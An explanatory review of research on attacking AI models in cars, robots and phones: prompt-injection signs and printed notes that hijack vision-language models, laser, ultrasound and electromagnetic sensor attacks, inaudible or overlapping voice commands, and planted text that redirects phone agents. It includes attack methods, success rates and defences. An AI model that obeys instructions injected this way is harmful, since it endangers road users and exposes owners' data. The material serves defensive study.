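Lidar doesn't make every car safer. If a fusion system relies almost entirely on its lidar, an attacker still has to fool only one sensor, although doing so with a laser or mirrors is harder than fooling a camera with a printed pattern. Extra sensors help most when the system can use each one to correct errors in the others. None of these studies tested the same attack on both a camera-only car and a car with several kinds of sensor while each drove itself, so how much extra sensors help on the road is unknown.

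## What changes when one large model runs the car or the robot?

The checks described so far compare the results of separate modules, such as the lists of objects detected by the camera and the lidar. Some newer cars and robots instead use a single neural network that turns sensor data into movements without producing such lists, so the checks have less to compare. If the network can also read, any words in front of the camera become an input channel.

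### From modules to a single model

A modular car passes along results that an engineer can inspect, such as "cyclist, 12 metres ahead, moving left". An end-to-end network goes straight from the sensor data x to the control signals y:

y = A(x)

Here y contains the steering, throttle and brake commands. The network A contains only long lists of unlabeled numbers. Engineers can train the whole network on how well the car drives, but they can't easily trace how a disturbed image leads to a wrong turn.

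A vision-language model outputs its decision as text. In DriveLM, a research system for driving, the model receives images from six cameras, answers a series of questions about the scene, and then gives an action such as braking or turning left. A vision-language-action model also produces the movement. *Phantom Menace* (Lu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes its two parts: a vision-language model that processes the images and the instruction, and a decoder that converts the result into robot movements. Some driving models also write out their reasoning. *ReasonBreak* (2026) expresses this as (r, τ) = f(v, t), where v is the images, t the text input, r the written reasoning and τ the planned trajectory.

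Developers hope such models will handle rare situations, like a handwritten detour sign, for which nobody wrote a rule or collected enough training data.

It is harder to establish which cars on sale rely on such models. Mobileye told The Drive that a misleading sign would matter only if a car relied solely on a vision-language-action model for sensing and control, and that it combines several AI models with safety rules it can prove mathematically (Ismail, 2026, *Research Shows How Self-Driving AI Can Be Hijacked*). An unnamed source at a self-driving firm told Ismail that some companies claim to use AI end to end, but that no production car was yet governed solely by a vision-language model. This is weak evidence about cars in October, because it comes from one anonymous person in February 2026. Ling, Hu and colleagues (2026) similarly write in *Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large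 Vision–Language Models* that vision-language models are still too slow for safety-critical control and mostly help to describe and interpret the road scene. Robots may be ahead of cars in adopting vision-language-action models, since Lu and colleagues report their growing use in factories, healthcare and homes.

### How words in view become instructions

A conventional sign detector picks from a fixed list of signs, so it cannot interpret a sentence written on a piece of cardboard. A vision-language model can read the sentence, and it converts the image and its written task into the same kind of internal representation. Nothing in that representation reliably marks the task as a command and the image as scenery. An attacker therefore needs only nearby access to attempt an indirect prompt injection with a printed roadside sign.

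Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025), in *CHAI*, developed a method for finding signs that work. Their attacker can't touch the vehicle or see inside the model, but can query the same model beforehand and knows the standing instructions that the vehicle gives it. The attacker looks for one sign that works on many images of a scene:

maximise over π: Σᵢ 1[ f(p, g(Iᵢ; π)) = yᵢ ]

Iᵢ is an image, π is the sign's wording and appearance, and g inserts the sign into the image. f is the model's answer given the resulting image and the vehicle's instructions p, and yᵢ is the answer the attacker wants. The bracket is 1 when the two answers match and 0 otherwise, so the sum is the number of images on which the sign works.

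There are too many possible wordings to try them all, so the search has two stages. In the first, another language model proposes short phrases, receives feedback on which ones worked, and proposes more, to produce a list of about ten. In the second, a program tries combinations of these phrases and colours. It draws a batch at random, keeps the best, and draws the next batch from combinations similar to those.

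The team tested the signs on three research systems. A drone had to choose between an empty roof and a crowded one for an emergency landing. DriveLM had to choose a car's next action, for example at a crossing with pedestrians. CloudTrack, which follows objects from a drone, had to find a particular police car. In a fourth test, a small robot car faced an obstacle in a hallway. The table shows how often two models gave the answer the attacker wanted. The drone and DriveLM rows use images that were not used to design the signs.

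| Task | GPT-4o, no sign | GPT-4o, sign | InternVL, no sign | InternVL, sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone landing | 0% | 71.4% | 21.9% | 52.2% |
| DriveLM | 2.1% | 81.9% | 33.1% | 51.3% |
| CloudTrack | 0% | 91.0% | 15.0% | 66.5% |
| Robot car, sign on the obstacle | 4.3% | 87.8% | 17.4% | 54.3% |
| Robot car, sign beside the route | 4.3% | 92.5% | 17.4% | 42.1% |

The best-known figures from this work, all given in the paper's introduction, are 81.8% for DriveLM, 68.1% for drone landing and 95.5% for CloudTrack. The paper's results table, for the images used in the design, gives the same figure for DriveLM but 72.8% for landing and 92.0% to 92.5% for CloudTrack.

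InternVL, a smaller model with openly available parameters, had lower attack success rates than GPT-4o, but it often made the wrong choice even with no sign in view, so the lower rates don't make it the safer driver. On DriveLM, the sign added 18 percentage points to InternVL's error rate and 80 to GPT-4o's. Burbano and colleagues attribute the difference on new images to GPT-4o's better text recognition. If they are right, making a model better at reading text can also make it easier to hijack.

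The wording mattered more than the appearance. In the landing task with GPT-4o, a poorly chosen phrase in optimised colours worked 6.3% of the time, a good phrase in plain colours 25.5%, and a good phrase in optimised colours 72.8%. SceneTAP, an earlier method that writes a new text for each image in a single attempt, managed 6.3% on the same task and a much better 77.0% on CloudTrack. (An adversarial patch without readable text, covering 5.5% of the image, reached 10% in the landing task on a different model.)

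GPT-4o's explanations show that it detected the danger. In the hallway, its answer mentioned a possible collision, then cited the sign as a reason to think the way was safe. Signs in Chinese, Spanish and a mixture of Spanish and English also worked, so bystanders might not understand the instructions to the car.

These tests are only slightly closer to real driving than edited photographs are. In a flight simulator, the drone always landed on the clear roof when there was no sign, but chose the hazardous roof in 92% of runs when the sign was present. Each run replayed the same flight path. For the robot car, the team photographed the scene from the robot's viewpoint under different lighting, so the rates appear to count the model's commands, not collisions.

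### Attackers who know less

CHAI assumes that the attacker knows the vehicle's instructions, which a stranger in the street may not. Ling and colleagues dropped that assumption. They selected texts in advance that many models read and follow, then looked for places in the scene that a model attends to. In tests of question answering, planning and navigation across ten models, they report success rates of 70% to 98% in simulation and over 80% with a camera on a ground vehicle, including under motion blur and changing light.

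Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues (2026), in *Hijacking Robots with a Piece of Paper*, tested which kinds of printed text can hijack a robot. They photographed a table with fruit, vegetables and three coloured baskets, added one of 20 printed notes, and had three models plan a robot arm's next move. The attacks succeeded in 27.0% of trials with GPT-4o, 29.4% with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5.0% with Qwen3-VL-32B. Notes that resembled ordinary labels never worked, but notes written to look like orders from an operator or a safety system worked 57% to 80% of the time on GPT-4o and Gemini, depending on how the real operator had phrased the task.

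More detailed orders from the operator didn't help. Notes that rewrote the sorting rule always failed when the operator only named a basket. When the operator spelled out the whole rule, the notes succeeded 20% of the time with GPT-4o and 38% with Gemini, apparently because they had a rule to replace.

The study's 5,670 trials contain less information than 5,670 distinct trials would, because the researchers repeated each combination ten times at a setting that makes answers nearly identical. Each model faced 180 combinations of note, layout and command. Samarakoon and colleagues' explanation for Qwen's resistance is also doubtful. They attribute it to inattention and write that Qwen complied whenever its reasoning mentioned the note, but by their own percentages, Qwen mentioned and rejected the note in about 345 trials and complied in about 90. Qwen may instead have been better at putting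 the operator first.

*Devil in the Lens* (2026) tested 12 models for wearable devices such as smart glasses and concluded that stronger reasoning doesn't necessarily protect against instructions in the scene. Requests for directions and safety judgements were among the most vulnerable. Text in the scene can also do harm by delaying a decision, even if it doesn't change it. *Overthink-Triggered Slowdown Attacks on LVLM-Based Robotic Systems* (2026) studies text that makes a robot's model reason for too long. A car at 50 km/h travels about 14 metres during each second of delay.

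### Treating text as information

The simplest defence is to tell the model to ignore instructions in the scene. Samarakoon and colleagues compared this with two other defences. In one, the same model checks, in a separate query, whether the plan still follows the operator's command. In the other, software finds all text in the image and paints over it before the model receives the image. The table gives the attack success rates.

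| Defence | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3-VL-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.0% | 29.4% | 5.0% |
| Instruction to ignore scene text | 6.7% | 0.3% | 0% |
| Second check of the plan | 4.1% | 2.9% | 0% |
| Painting over text | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The averages don't show that some defences failed completely on particular notes. Under the most detailed command, GPT-4o followed two of the notes every time, even when instructed to ignore them. None of the defences made the robot worse at sorting fruit, but that task requires no reading. Blocking the model from seeing text would stop a robot from fetching the right medicine and make a car miss a sign saying that the bridge ahead is out.

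*If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!* (Chang, Xue and colleagues, 2026) studies this conflict. A sign telling traffic to turn right may lead a car around a roadblock, belong to a car park unrelated to the journey, or send the car off a cliff. A filter that checks only the words can't tell these cases apart. The researchers tested seven models with both helpful and misleading text. The models often made little use of either, and those with better spatial perception tended to follow misleading text more readily than helpful warnings. Six existing defences blocked too many helpful warnings.

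Their own system separates perception from decision-making and assesses how reliable each visual cue is before the robot acts on it. It kept more than 95% of the helpful cues and cut the success of misleading ones to about 3%. That is the best result so far for a defence that still lets the robot read, although the main robot test used only 100 cases, built from household scenes. If the 3% rate held on a road, where a misleading sign can stay up all day, about 30 of every 1,000 passing cars would follow it.

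Burbano and colleagues discuss authentication, in which a robot obeys only people it can identify. This suits a household with a few known members, but a car on a public street may need to obey a road worker it has never encountered, holding a sign that isn't in any database.

### Disturbing the senses of a single model

An attacker can also degrade the model's input by interfering with its sensors. Lu and colleagues simulated eight sensor attacks on four vision-language-action models that control robot arms. Six targeted the cameras with lasers, projected light, ultrasound or electromagnetic interference. The ultrasound disturbs the motion sensor used to steady the image, so the camera compensates for shaking that isn't happening and blurs the picture. The other two targeted the microphone, either drowning out the spoken instruction or adding one that told the robot to stay still.

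Each model was tested on four sets of simulated tasks. OpenVLA was the most fragile. On tasks that varied the position of objects, even weak blur cut its success rate from 84.7% to 3.4%. pi0 was much more robust, which the researchers credit to its use of several cameras. They then ran the attacks on a real robot arm picking up and placing a block, with ten trials for each attack. The table shows how often pi0 completed its task. The simulated range covers the four sets of tasks, with the camera attacks at their strongest setting.

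| Attack | pi0 in simulation | pi0 on the real arm |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85–99% | 10 of 10 |
| Laser blinding | 24–78% | 0 of 10 |
| Projected light | 77–98% | 1 of 10 |
| Electromagnetic colour stripes | 81–99% | 6 of 10 |
| Electromagnetic image truncation | 45–95% | 0 of 10 |
| Laser colour stripes | 40–96% | 3 of 10 |
| Ultrasound blur | 31–83% | 1 of 10 |
| Instruction drowned out | 5–28% | 0 of 10 |
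| Instruction added | 57–92% | 9 of 10 |

In Lu and colleagues' tests, projected light hardly affected pi0 in simulation but caused nine out of ten attempts to fail on a real arm, although the paper describes the real and simulated results as closely aligned. Under attack, the arm dropped objects, hit its surroundings, picked up the wrong things or moved erratically. It had learned its task from one hour of demonstrations, which may have left it less able to cope with the attack. Whatever the cause, a good score in a simulator is poor evidence that such a model will withstand an attack on its cameras.

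Adding disturbed images to the training data made the models more resistant to camera attacks. On one set of tasks, OpenVLA's success rate under medium blur rose from zero to 66.6%, but with truncated images it was still only 3.4%. The models also lost about 3% of their performance on clean images. The researchers trained and tested the models on the same six kinds of camera attack, so a new kind might still succeed.

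### Driving under attack in simulation

*AD2* (Sahu, Hazra and colleagues, 2026, at the computer-vision conference WACV) tested two end-to-end driving networks, Transfuser and Interfuser, in closed loop on a 1,130-metre route through dense simulated traffic. The researchers altered the camera images while the other sensors kept working normally. They imitated blur caused by sound, colour stripes caused by electromagnetic interference, and small digital changes that create ghost objects. On a real car, creating the ghost objects would require software access, because the attacker changes the image after the camera has taken it.

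The driving score multiplies the percentage of the route completed by a penalty for each offence:

score = R × P

Hitting another vehicle multiplies P by 0.6, and running a red light multiplies it by 0.7. A car that finishes the route but does both scores 100 × 0.6 × 0.7 = 42. The table shows the scores for the stronger versions of the stripes and ghosts when the attack altered every image, every fourth image or every eleventh image.

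| Network and attack | Every image | Every fourth | Every eleventh |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transfuser (100 without attack), blur | 0.1 | 18 | 36 |
| Transfuser, colour stripes | 0.3 | 100 | 21.6 |
| Transfuser, ghost objects | 5.4 | 21.6 | 60 |
| Interfuser (74.2 without attack), blur | 1.5 | 26.1 | 70 |
| Interfuser, colour stripes | 60 | 12.6 | 100 |
| Interfuser, ghost objects | 50 | 35 | 42 |

Constant blur ruined both networks' driving, although their other sensors were intact. The other results follow no clear pattern. Stripes in every fourth image had no effect on Transfuser, while stripes in every eleventh led to several offences. Interfuser scored better with occasional stripes than with no attack. The researchers suggest that the effect depends on whether a stripe covers something important. The scores also appear to come from single runs on one route, so chance probably plays a large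 part.

A car can also score low without crashing. With stripes in every image, Transfuser got stuck after about 3 metres, so it had no recorded offences.

The researchers also built a detector that compares the three camera views with one another and with the previous moment. It classified all 4,450 test samples correctly, taking a fraction of a millisecond for each. But it was trained on the same three attacks used in the test, and the attackers didn't know about it. The researchers left the question of how the car should respond to an alarm for future work.

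### Would the rest of the car stop it?

None of these experiments used a production car. CHAI's targets were general-purpose models not trained specifically for driving, and one of them, GPT-4o, dates from 2024. Mobileye also relies on the guardian subsystem and shared maps described earlier, and the maps can show whether other drivers ignored a new sign.

The opposing argument is that these protections may not help if the model makes the final decision. A radar that detects a pedestrian can't prevent a collision if the same model weighs the radar data against a sign and decides to drive on. CHAI supports the part of this argument about the model's decisions, because GPT-4o identified the hazard and still chose to proceed. But the study didn't measure how often an independent brake would have overruled those decisions.

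Interfuser offers a little evidence about such a layer because it has a safety controller that restricts the network's commands. Sahu and colleagues attribute Interfuser's smaller losses to the controller, although the two networks also differ in other ways. The controller didn't protect the car against constant blur. It was also so cautious that, even without an attack, Interfuser drove slowly, stopped often and ran out of time three quarters of the way along the route.

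How much a safety layer helps probably depends on the sign's instruction. A layer with its own lidar or radar should stop the car from driving into people on a crossing, whatever the model has read. It is less likely to block a turn into an empty street or a stop at the kerb, because both are physically safe. A map can catch some of those cases, such as a turn into a one-way street from the wrong end. For the others, the car would have to judge whether the instruction makes sense for its journey, and the sign has already distorted that judgement. Neither CHAI nor the closed-loop study tested such a sign on a complete car with an independent safety layer.

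## Can a stranger's sound, light or radio signal operate a phone?

A voice assistant processes whatever reaches the phone's microphone, including some signals that people can't hear. Researchers have operated phones with ultrasound, laser light and electromagnetic interference, mostly at short range and on models that are now several years old. In *Piggybacking on Perception* (2026), Liu, Li and colleagues attacked a commercial phone while people were talking to its assistant.

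### Why a microphone picks up ultrasound

People can hear sounds up to about 20,000 cycles per second (20 kHz). A phone filters out higher frequencies before it digitises a recording, so an ultrasonic command shouldn't reach the assistant. But the filter comes after the microphone and its amplifier, which both slightly distort the signal. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *DolphinAttack*, approximate the distortion with a squared term:

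output = A · s + B · s²

Here s is the incoming sound, and A and B set the size of the normal and the distorted part. The attacker uses a recorded voice m(t) to vary the loudness of an ultrasonic tone of frequency f:

s(t) = (1 + m(t)) · cos(2πft)

Squaring this produces one part at twice the ultrasonic frequency, which the filter removes, and one part that it lets through:

(B/2) · (1 + 2m(t) + m(t)²)

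The middle term is the original voice, now at ordinary speech frequencies, and the last term is added distortion. *A Portable and Stealthy Inaudible Voice Attack Based on Acoustic Metamaterials* (2025) uses the same derivation, so researchers were still refining the attack eight years later.

*DolphinAttack* (2017) tested 16 devices in an office. With the assistant already active, an iPhone 4s accepted ultrasonic commands from 175 centimetres away. An iPhone 7 Plus, the newest iPhone in the test, accepted them only from 18 centimetres, and a Nexus 5X only from 6. *Inaudible Voice Commands*, also from 2017, reported high success rates on an Android phone more than three metres away.

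Raising an ultrasonic speaker's power extends the range, but the speaker then distorts the signal too, which makes the command audible to people in the room. One team reduced this problem by spreading the signal over 61 speakers, but still reached only 7.6 metres in the open.

### Light that the assistant treats as a voice

Sugawara, Genkin and colleagues (2020), in *Light Commands*, achieved a much longer range with a laser whose brightness followed the waveform of a recorded voice. A phone's microphone contains a thin membrane that bends with air pressure and a circuit that turns this movement into a voltage. The light creates a current in the circuit, and the researchers think it also makes the membrane vibrate. When they covered the circuit with opaque epoxy, light aimed at the circuit no longer produced a signal, but light aimed at the membrane still did.

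The laser worked on an iPhone XR from 10 metres and on a Samsung Galaxy S9 and a Google Pixel 2 from 5 metres. The researchers counted a distance only if the phone recognised four different commands three times in a row. Some smart speakers needed far less light and responded from 110 metres, the full length of the test corridor. One speaker responded to a laser from a bell tower 75 metres away, through a closed double-glazed window.

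Each phone stood on a tripod with its microphone facing the laser, so a phone in someone's hand or pocket would be a much harder target. The beam hit only one of each device's several microphones. A real voice reaches all of them, so a phone could reject a command that only one microphone picks up, but none of the tested devices checked for this.

Sugawara and colleagues shared their findings with Apple, Google and Amazon before publishing them in November 2019. The phones they tested came out in 2017 and 2018, so the distances they reported may not apply to phones on sale today.

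### Talking over the owner

Earlier attacks usually assumed a quiet room and an idle phone. Liu and colleagues studied an attack in which someone nearby plays a second command over the owner's voice while the owner is already talking to an agent. The attack is black-box and uses only sound. The attacker doesn't know the model's standing instructions, can't control what the owner says, and doesn't need perfect timing.

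The team disguised the second command in ten ways. Two were meant to make it inaudible, five made it sound like noise or a whisper, and three changed its speed or used a dialect or a foreign language, so that bystanders might notice a voice without understanding it. Each injected command began with a phrase suggesting that a new task had started. Phrases that presented the previous task as finished worked best, in 61% of cases, compared with 20% for phrases that imitated the model's own reasoning.

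The researchers mixed the attacks with ordinary requests and gave them to 11 models, which could use more than 50 simulated tools. The table shows how often the models followed the attacker, with and without a defence the team developed.

| Disguise | Average of 11 models | Gemini 3 Pro | Average with the defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ultrasound, as in DolphinAttack | 81.6% | 92.0% | 34.0% |
| Pulses | 75.5% | 91.0% | 25.1% |
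| Foreign language | 72.4% | 90.5% | 29.0% |
| High-frequency sound | 70.6% | 86.5% | 2.3% |
| Dialect | 56.2% | 70.5% | 18.8% |
| Noise texture | 49.0% | 74.0% | 6.2% |
| Changed speed | 42.3% | 78.5% | 20.4% |
| Scrambled frequencies | 33.0% | 66.0% | 2.3% |
| Inverted frequencies | 7.6% | 26.0% | 0.7% |
| Whisper | 5.8% | 16.0% | 0.6% |

The attack often stopped the models from completing the owner's request, which could alert the owner. On average, the models completed 76% of ordinary requests without an attack and 25% with one. But sometimes the attack succeeded and the owner still got the expected answer. Under the high-frequency attack, Gemini 3 Pro followed the attacker in 86.5% of runs and completed the owner's request in 51%, so it must have done both in at least 37.5%.

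Liu and colleagues suggest that more capable models may be easier to attack. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had the lowest average attack success rate, 27%, but it completed only 42% of ordinary requests when there was no attack. Capability can't be the whole explanation, because Qwen3-Omni-Flash and Gemini 3 Pro handled ordinary requests about equally well (93.5% and 93%), yet attacks succeeded in 45% of runs on Qwen3-Omni-Flash and 69% on Gemini 3 Pro.

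These rates come from a sandbox, and another AI model helped judge the results. They measure which instruction a model tried to carry out, not whether a real banking app or phone would have allowed it. The sounds were mixed digitally, so the ultrasound result doesn't include the losses in a real room and microphone.

### From the sandbox to a real phone

In physical tests with the loudspeaker half a metre from the microphone, the average success rate fell from 69% straight ahead to 28% at a right angle. Success also generally fell with distance, most clearly for the inaudible attacks.

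The foreign-language attack was more robust. The researchers tested it on three further, unnamed models at 2, 3, 4 and 5 metres, and it worked in 10 of the 12 combinations of model and distance. One model resisted it at 3 metres but not at 4 or 5, so the results, with only one for each combination, are too erratic to give a success rate for each distance.

The study gives no attack success rates for different noise levels. It includes a demonstration in an office, but the text calls the office noisy and the accompanying figure calls it quiet.

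That demonstration used a Doubao AI Smartphone, a commercial phone with a built-in agent. While the user talked to the assistant, a barely perceptible command made the phone share the user's live location through a map app and text the attacker the link.

Twenty volunteers from the researchers' laboratory also used the phone without knowing when an attack would come. The inaudible attacks succeeded about 60% of the time, and few volunteers noticed them. When the attacks used dialects or foreign languages, the volunteers often noticed a voice but didn't understand the command.

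This is the strongest evidence in the study, because a phone that people can buy carried out the attacker's command during a normal conversation. But it covers only one phone model and a small group of people. The researchers reported the problem to the Doubao and Qwen teams but don't claim that either has confirmed or fixed it.

### Why an open conversation raises the stakes

Each command in the 2017 tests triggered one simple action, such as dialling a number or switching on airplane mode. The DolphinAttack paper counted an attack as successful only if the phone transcribed every word correctly.

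A multimodal agent is more flexible, which also helps an attacker. It can understand a command in another language or dialect, choose the apps it needs and carry out several steps. The location attack used two apps. In the sandbox, models also switched off a burglar alarm and set up forwarding of text messages that contain one-time security codes.

An agent that listens continuously also gives an attacker more time. Once a conversation is open, the agent treats the speech it hears as a possible request, so the attacker no longer has to wake it.

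### What the usual safeguards stop

Phones use speaker recognition to check that the speaker is the owner. Sugawara and colleagues found that Google's and Apple's systems checked only the wake phrase. A phone trained on a woman's voice would accept the phrase from her and then carry out a command spoken by a man. An attacker therefore needed only a short recording of the owner, or a similar voice. The researchers tried 18 synthetic English voices and found a match for each of the four phones and tablets they tested. In the DolphinAttack study, 35 of 89 synthetic voices woke a Siri that had been trained on a different voice.

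Speaker recognition may have become stricter since then, but a check on the wake phrase can't stop a stranger from talking over the owner once the owner has passed it.

The lock screen protects a phone left on a table. In the Light Commands tests, the Siri and Alexa apps required the user to unlock the phone before they would open a front door or disable an alarm. The lock helps less during a conversation, when the phone is often already unlocked.

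A confirmation prompt can still stop the attack, as long as the owner reads it and only the owner can answer it. If the agent accepts a spoken "yes", the attacker can supply that too. A tap on the screen is safer, and a fingerprint is safer still.

A spoken PIN protects the owner only if the system limits wrong guesses. Sugawara and colleagues tested a smart lock connected to a Google Home speaker and found no limit. A synthetic voice could try every four-digit code in about 36 hours.

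Liu and colleagues' own defence separates the recording into individual sources and compares the voices, so it works without a reference for the owner's voice. It blocks the request if a second voice seems to belong to someone else and contains a meaningful instruction. This reduced the attacks' average success rate across the ten disguises from 49% to 14%. In a comparison on one model, warnings in the model's instructions helped less. Such warnings take effect only after the model has received the mixed sound.

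The defence is least practical where people are talking nearby. It wrongly blocked no more than 1.5% of ordinary requests at a station, in street traffic, on a bus or in a park, but 14% in a cafeteria and 35% in a meeting room with several people talking. An attacker could also play back or clone the owner's voice, making the attacker's commands harder to tell from the owner's.

### False touches through a tabletop

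A touchscreen contains a grid of crossing electrodes that store a small charge wherever they cross. A finger changes the capacitance at the nearest crossing, which changes the measured voltage:

V = (ΔC / C) · V₀

ΔC is the change caused by the finger, C is a fixed capacitance in the measuring circuit, and V₀ is the voltage across the crossing. The phone registers a touch if V exceeds a threshold. An electric field from outside can also move charge on the electrodes, and the circuit can't tell the difference. Shan, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Invisible Finger*, calculate the field strength that has the same effect as a finger:

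E = Q / (ε₀ · εᵣ · A)

Q is the charge that a finger would move, A is the electrode area, and ε₀ and εᵣ describe how the insulating material responds to the field. The interference must also have a suitable frequency, because the phone measures the voltage only at certain moments.

In *GhostTouch*, Wang, Mitev and colleagues (2022) first used simple electrical pulses to produce false touches on 8 of 12 phones. Their refined attack could inject taps or swipes on nine models from up to 4 centimetres away. On a Nexus 5X, 62.5% of the targeted swipes worked. They also used the attack to answer a call, swipe to unlock a phone and enter a password. Their scenario was a phone lying face down above hidden equipment, and they cited a survey in which 54% of 3,246 people said they often or sometimes put their phones down that way.

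Shan and colleagues tested a similar situation with a fibreboard table 15 millimetres thick. A person placed an unlocked device face down above the antennas, at a random position and angle. The equipment located the device from the signals its screen gives off, then aimed a tap at an area the size of a confirmation button. This worked in 9 of 10 attempts on an iPhone 11 Pro and 6 of 10 on an iPad Pro.

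Longer sequences of taps were less reliable. Installing an app on a OnePlus 7 Pro took five taps in the right places and worked in 3 of 10 attempts. If the taps succeeded independently, each would have worked about 79% of the time (0.79⁵ ≈ 0.3). On the iPad, the attack's success rate fell from 100% through 10 millimetres of acrylic to 40% through 20 millimetres, and a copper sheet blocked the attack completely.

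A single false tap can also give an attacker audio access to the phone. The researchers used one to accept a connection request from their own wireless headphones, then spoke to Siri through them and had it read out new messages. A confirmation button is weaker protection on an unlocked phone lying face down than on one in its owner's hand. Locking the phone before putting it down prevents this attack, and a fingerprint check would stop an attacker who can only produce taps.

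TU Darmstadt's *Touchscreens* describes a 2022 variant that injects false touches through the charging socket and can also stop the screen from responding to real fingers. The attack needs contact access, which the owner may provide by plugging the phone into a manipulated charger. Possible defences include filtering the interfering signal and having the phone check whether a charger is reliable.

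### What a stranger can show the camera

A phone's camera is harder for an attacker to reach than its microphone because the owner usually chooses when to use the camera and where to point it. If the owner asks an agent about a poster, the model may also read an instruction printed on it. The earlier experiments with robots and with models for smart glasses make this plausible, but they don't give a success rate for phones.

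Attacks on face unlock have a different goal, which is to make the phone accept a false face. The attacker normally needs to hold the phone, which is contact access. A system that uses only an ordinary camera image has little information to distinguish a face from a good photograph. One that also measures depth can reject a flat picture, but may not reject a realistic mask. The risk therefore depends on the phone's sensors, so a result for one phone model may not apply to another.

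### Access and evidence for each channel

| Channel | Least access needed | Current phone tested? | Greatest distance reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ultrasound, phone otherwise idle | Nearby | No, phones from 2017 or earlier | More than 3 m |
| Sound during a conversation | Nearby | Yes, Doubao AI Smartphone | 5 m, on unnamed models |
| Laser on the microphone | Nearby | No, phones from 2017 and 2018 | 10 m |
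| Interference with the touchscreen | Nearby | No, phones from 2020 or earlier | 4 cm |
| Touchscreen through the charging socket | Contact | No, research from 2022 | Cable connection |
| Text in front of the camera | Nearby or content | No, robots and models for other devices | Depends on what the camera can read |
| False face for face unlock | Contact | Not covered by these studies | Within view of the front camera |

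The access a nearby attacker needs depends on the attack. An attacker using a laser can be in another part of the building, but one targeting the touchscreen has to prepare the table before the owner puts the phone on it.

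## What can a message, a web page or another app tell a phone's AI agent to do?

An adversary with content access can try to give a phone's AI agent instructions from anywhere, whereas someone who wants to talk over the phone's owner has to be in the room. The instructions can be in a text message, a calendar invitation or a product review, any of which the agent may read while it carries out the owner's request.

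### How a phone agent perceives

After each tap, a phone agent captures the new screen and sends it to a model, along with the owner's request and a record of earlier steps. The model then chooses the next action.

The capture can be a screenshot of the whole display or the accessibility tree, a structured description that Android provides for assistive software such as screen readers. The tree lists the text, position and function of each element on the screen. Deivasigamani, Alvi and colleagues (2026) explain in *Not an A11y* ("A11y" is short for "accessibility") that agents use the tree because it uses fewer resources and is more reliable than screenshots alone. A notification can reach the agent as a banner in the screenshot or as text in the tree.

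Both forms can include content the owner can't see. A screenshot can contain text too faint for human eyes, and the tree can contain elements that the app never displays.

### How a stranger's text joins the request

Suppose a phone's owner asks when a bakery closes. The agent opens the bakery's page in a map app, which shows the opening hours and some reviews. One reviewer has written that assistants answering questions about the bakery should also mention its cinnamon buns. If the agent replies that the bakery closes at six and has good cinnamon buns, the reviewer has changed the agent's answer.

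The model chooses each action from everything it has received so far:

aₜ = f(s, u, o₁, …, oₜ)

Here s is the developer's standing instructions, u is the owner's request, and o₁ to oₜ are the screens captured up to step t. Only u comes from the owner, but the model may also treat the review in oₜ as a command, just as a car's model may treat a roadside sign as one. Developers can add labels that mark where the screen text begins. The model is trained to follow these labels, but nothing in the phone forces it to.

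Telling the agent to ignore every instruction on the screen wouldn't work either. Apps routinely display instructions to swipe, enter a code or choose a delivery time, and the agent has to follow them to finish its task. It would have to judge which instructions serve the owner's request, and a skilled attacker can make malicious instructions appear to serve it.

### Attacks that need only content

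*MobileWorldSafety* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested how often agents follow such text. Its 142 tasks used 13 real Android apps running on emulators (software copies of a phone). The owner's request was always harmless, but the researchers planted instructions in messages, web pages, social posts, stored files, calendar entries or the output of connected tools. Software checked the phone's final state, for example whether an email had gone to the attacker's address. A language model judged the unclear cases and agreed with human reviewers in 92.1% of the 76 cases the researchers compared.

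The percentages in the table cover only the tasks in which the agent reached the planted text.

| Agent | Tasks that reached the text | Followed it, at least partly | Resisted and finished the owner's task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 130 | 66.9% | 30.0% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 124 | 51.6% | 46.8% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 118 | 49.2% | 43.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 120 | 47.5% | 44.2% |
| GUI-Owl-1.5-32B | 106 | 44.3% | 50.9% |
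| MAI-UI-8B | 89 | 40.4% | 47.2% |

The last two models were built to operate screens. MAI-UI-8B failed to reach the planted text in 53 of the 142 tasks, so these two models weren't scored on the same tasks as the others and may only look safer. If MAI-UI-8B got stuck mainly on the harder tasks, its 40.4% isn't comparable with Gemini's 66.9%.

The agents ran without added safety instructions, which a product's maker would normally include. The emulated apps also lacked any filtering that a mail provider might apply before delivering a message. The rates are therefore better evidence about the models than about any phone on sale.

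Deivasigamani and colleagues compared the channels on physical Android phones. They tested two agent frameworks, MobileRun and Mobile-Use, each with two models. In eight of the nine attacks, the planted text was an instruction to leave the task, open the phone's settings and report the build number, which is harmless information. An attack counted as successful only if the agent disclosed the number. The ninth attack altered an app guide that MobileRun consults when planning, and was meant to trigger a different unauthorised action.

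The researchers placed all the text themselves. The access column is an interpretation of what an outsider would need to do the same.

| Channel | Access an outsider needs | MobileRun, Gemma 4 | MobileRun, Qwen3.6 | Mobile-Use, Gemma 4 | Mobile-Use, Qwen3.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notification | Content | 80% | 25% | 80% | 0% |
| Web page | Content | 95% | 60% | 100% | 80% |
| Calendar event | Content | 70% | 60% | 60% | 0% |
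| Note | Content, if the note is shared | 90% | 90% | 100% | 0% |
| Contact's notes field | Content, if the owner imports the contact | 85% | 65% | 60% | 0% |
| Overlay in the browser | Content or software | 75% | 20% | 60% | 0% |
| Overlay during a task in another app | Usually software | 50% | 5% | 60% | 0% |
| Hidden accessibility element in an app | Software | 95% | 65% | 80% | 40% |
| Stored guide for the agent | Software or supply | 100% | 100% | Not applicable | Not applicable |

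Some of the highest attack success rates were for channels that strangers can rarely use. For example, the test used a contact called "Mom", and few people would import their mother's details from a stranger. But anyone can publish a web page, and attacks through web pages worked at least 60% of the time in every combination.

Each Mobile-Use figure comes from five runs, so one run changes it by 20 percentage points. Each MobileRun figure comes from 20 runs, or ten for the stored guide. The overall averages are 82.2% and 54.4% for MobileRun and 75.0% and 15.0% for Mobile-Use, but only MobileRun's include the stored guide attack. Without it, MobileRun's averages are 80% and about 49%, which still leaves most of Mobile-Use's advantage with Qwen3.6.

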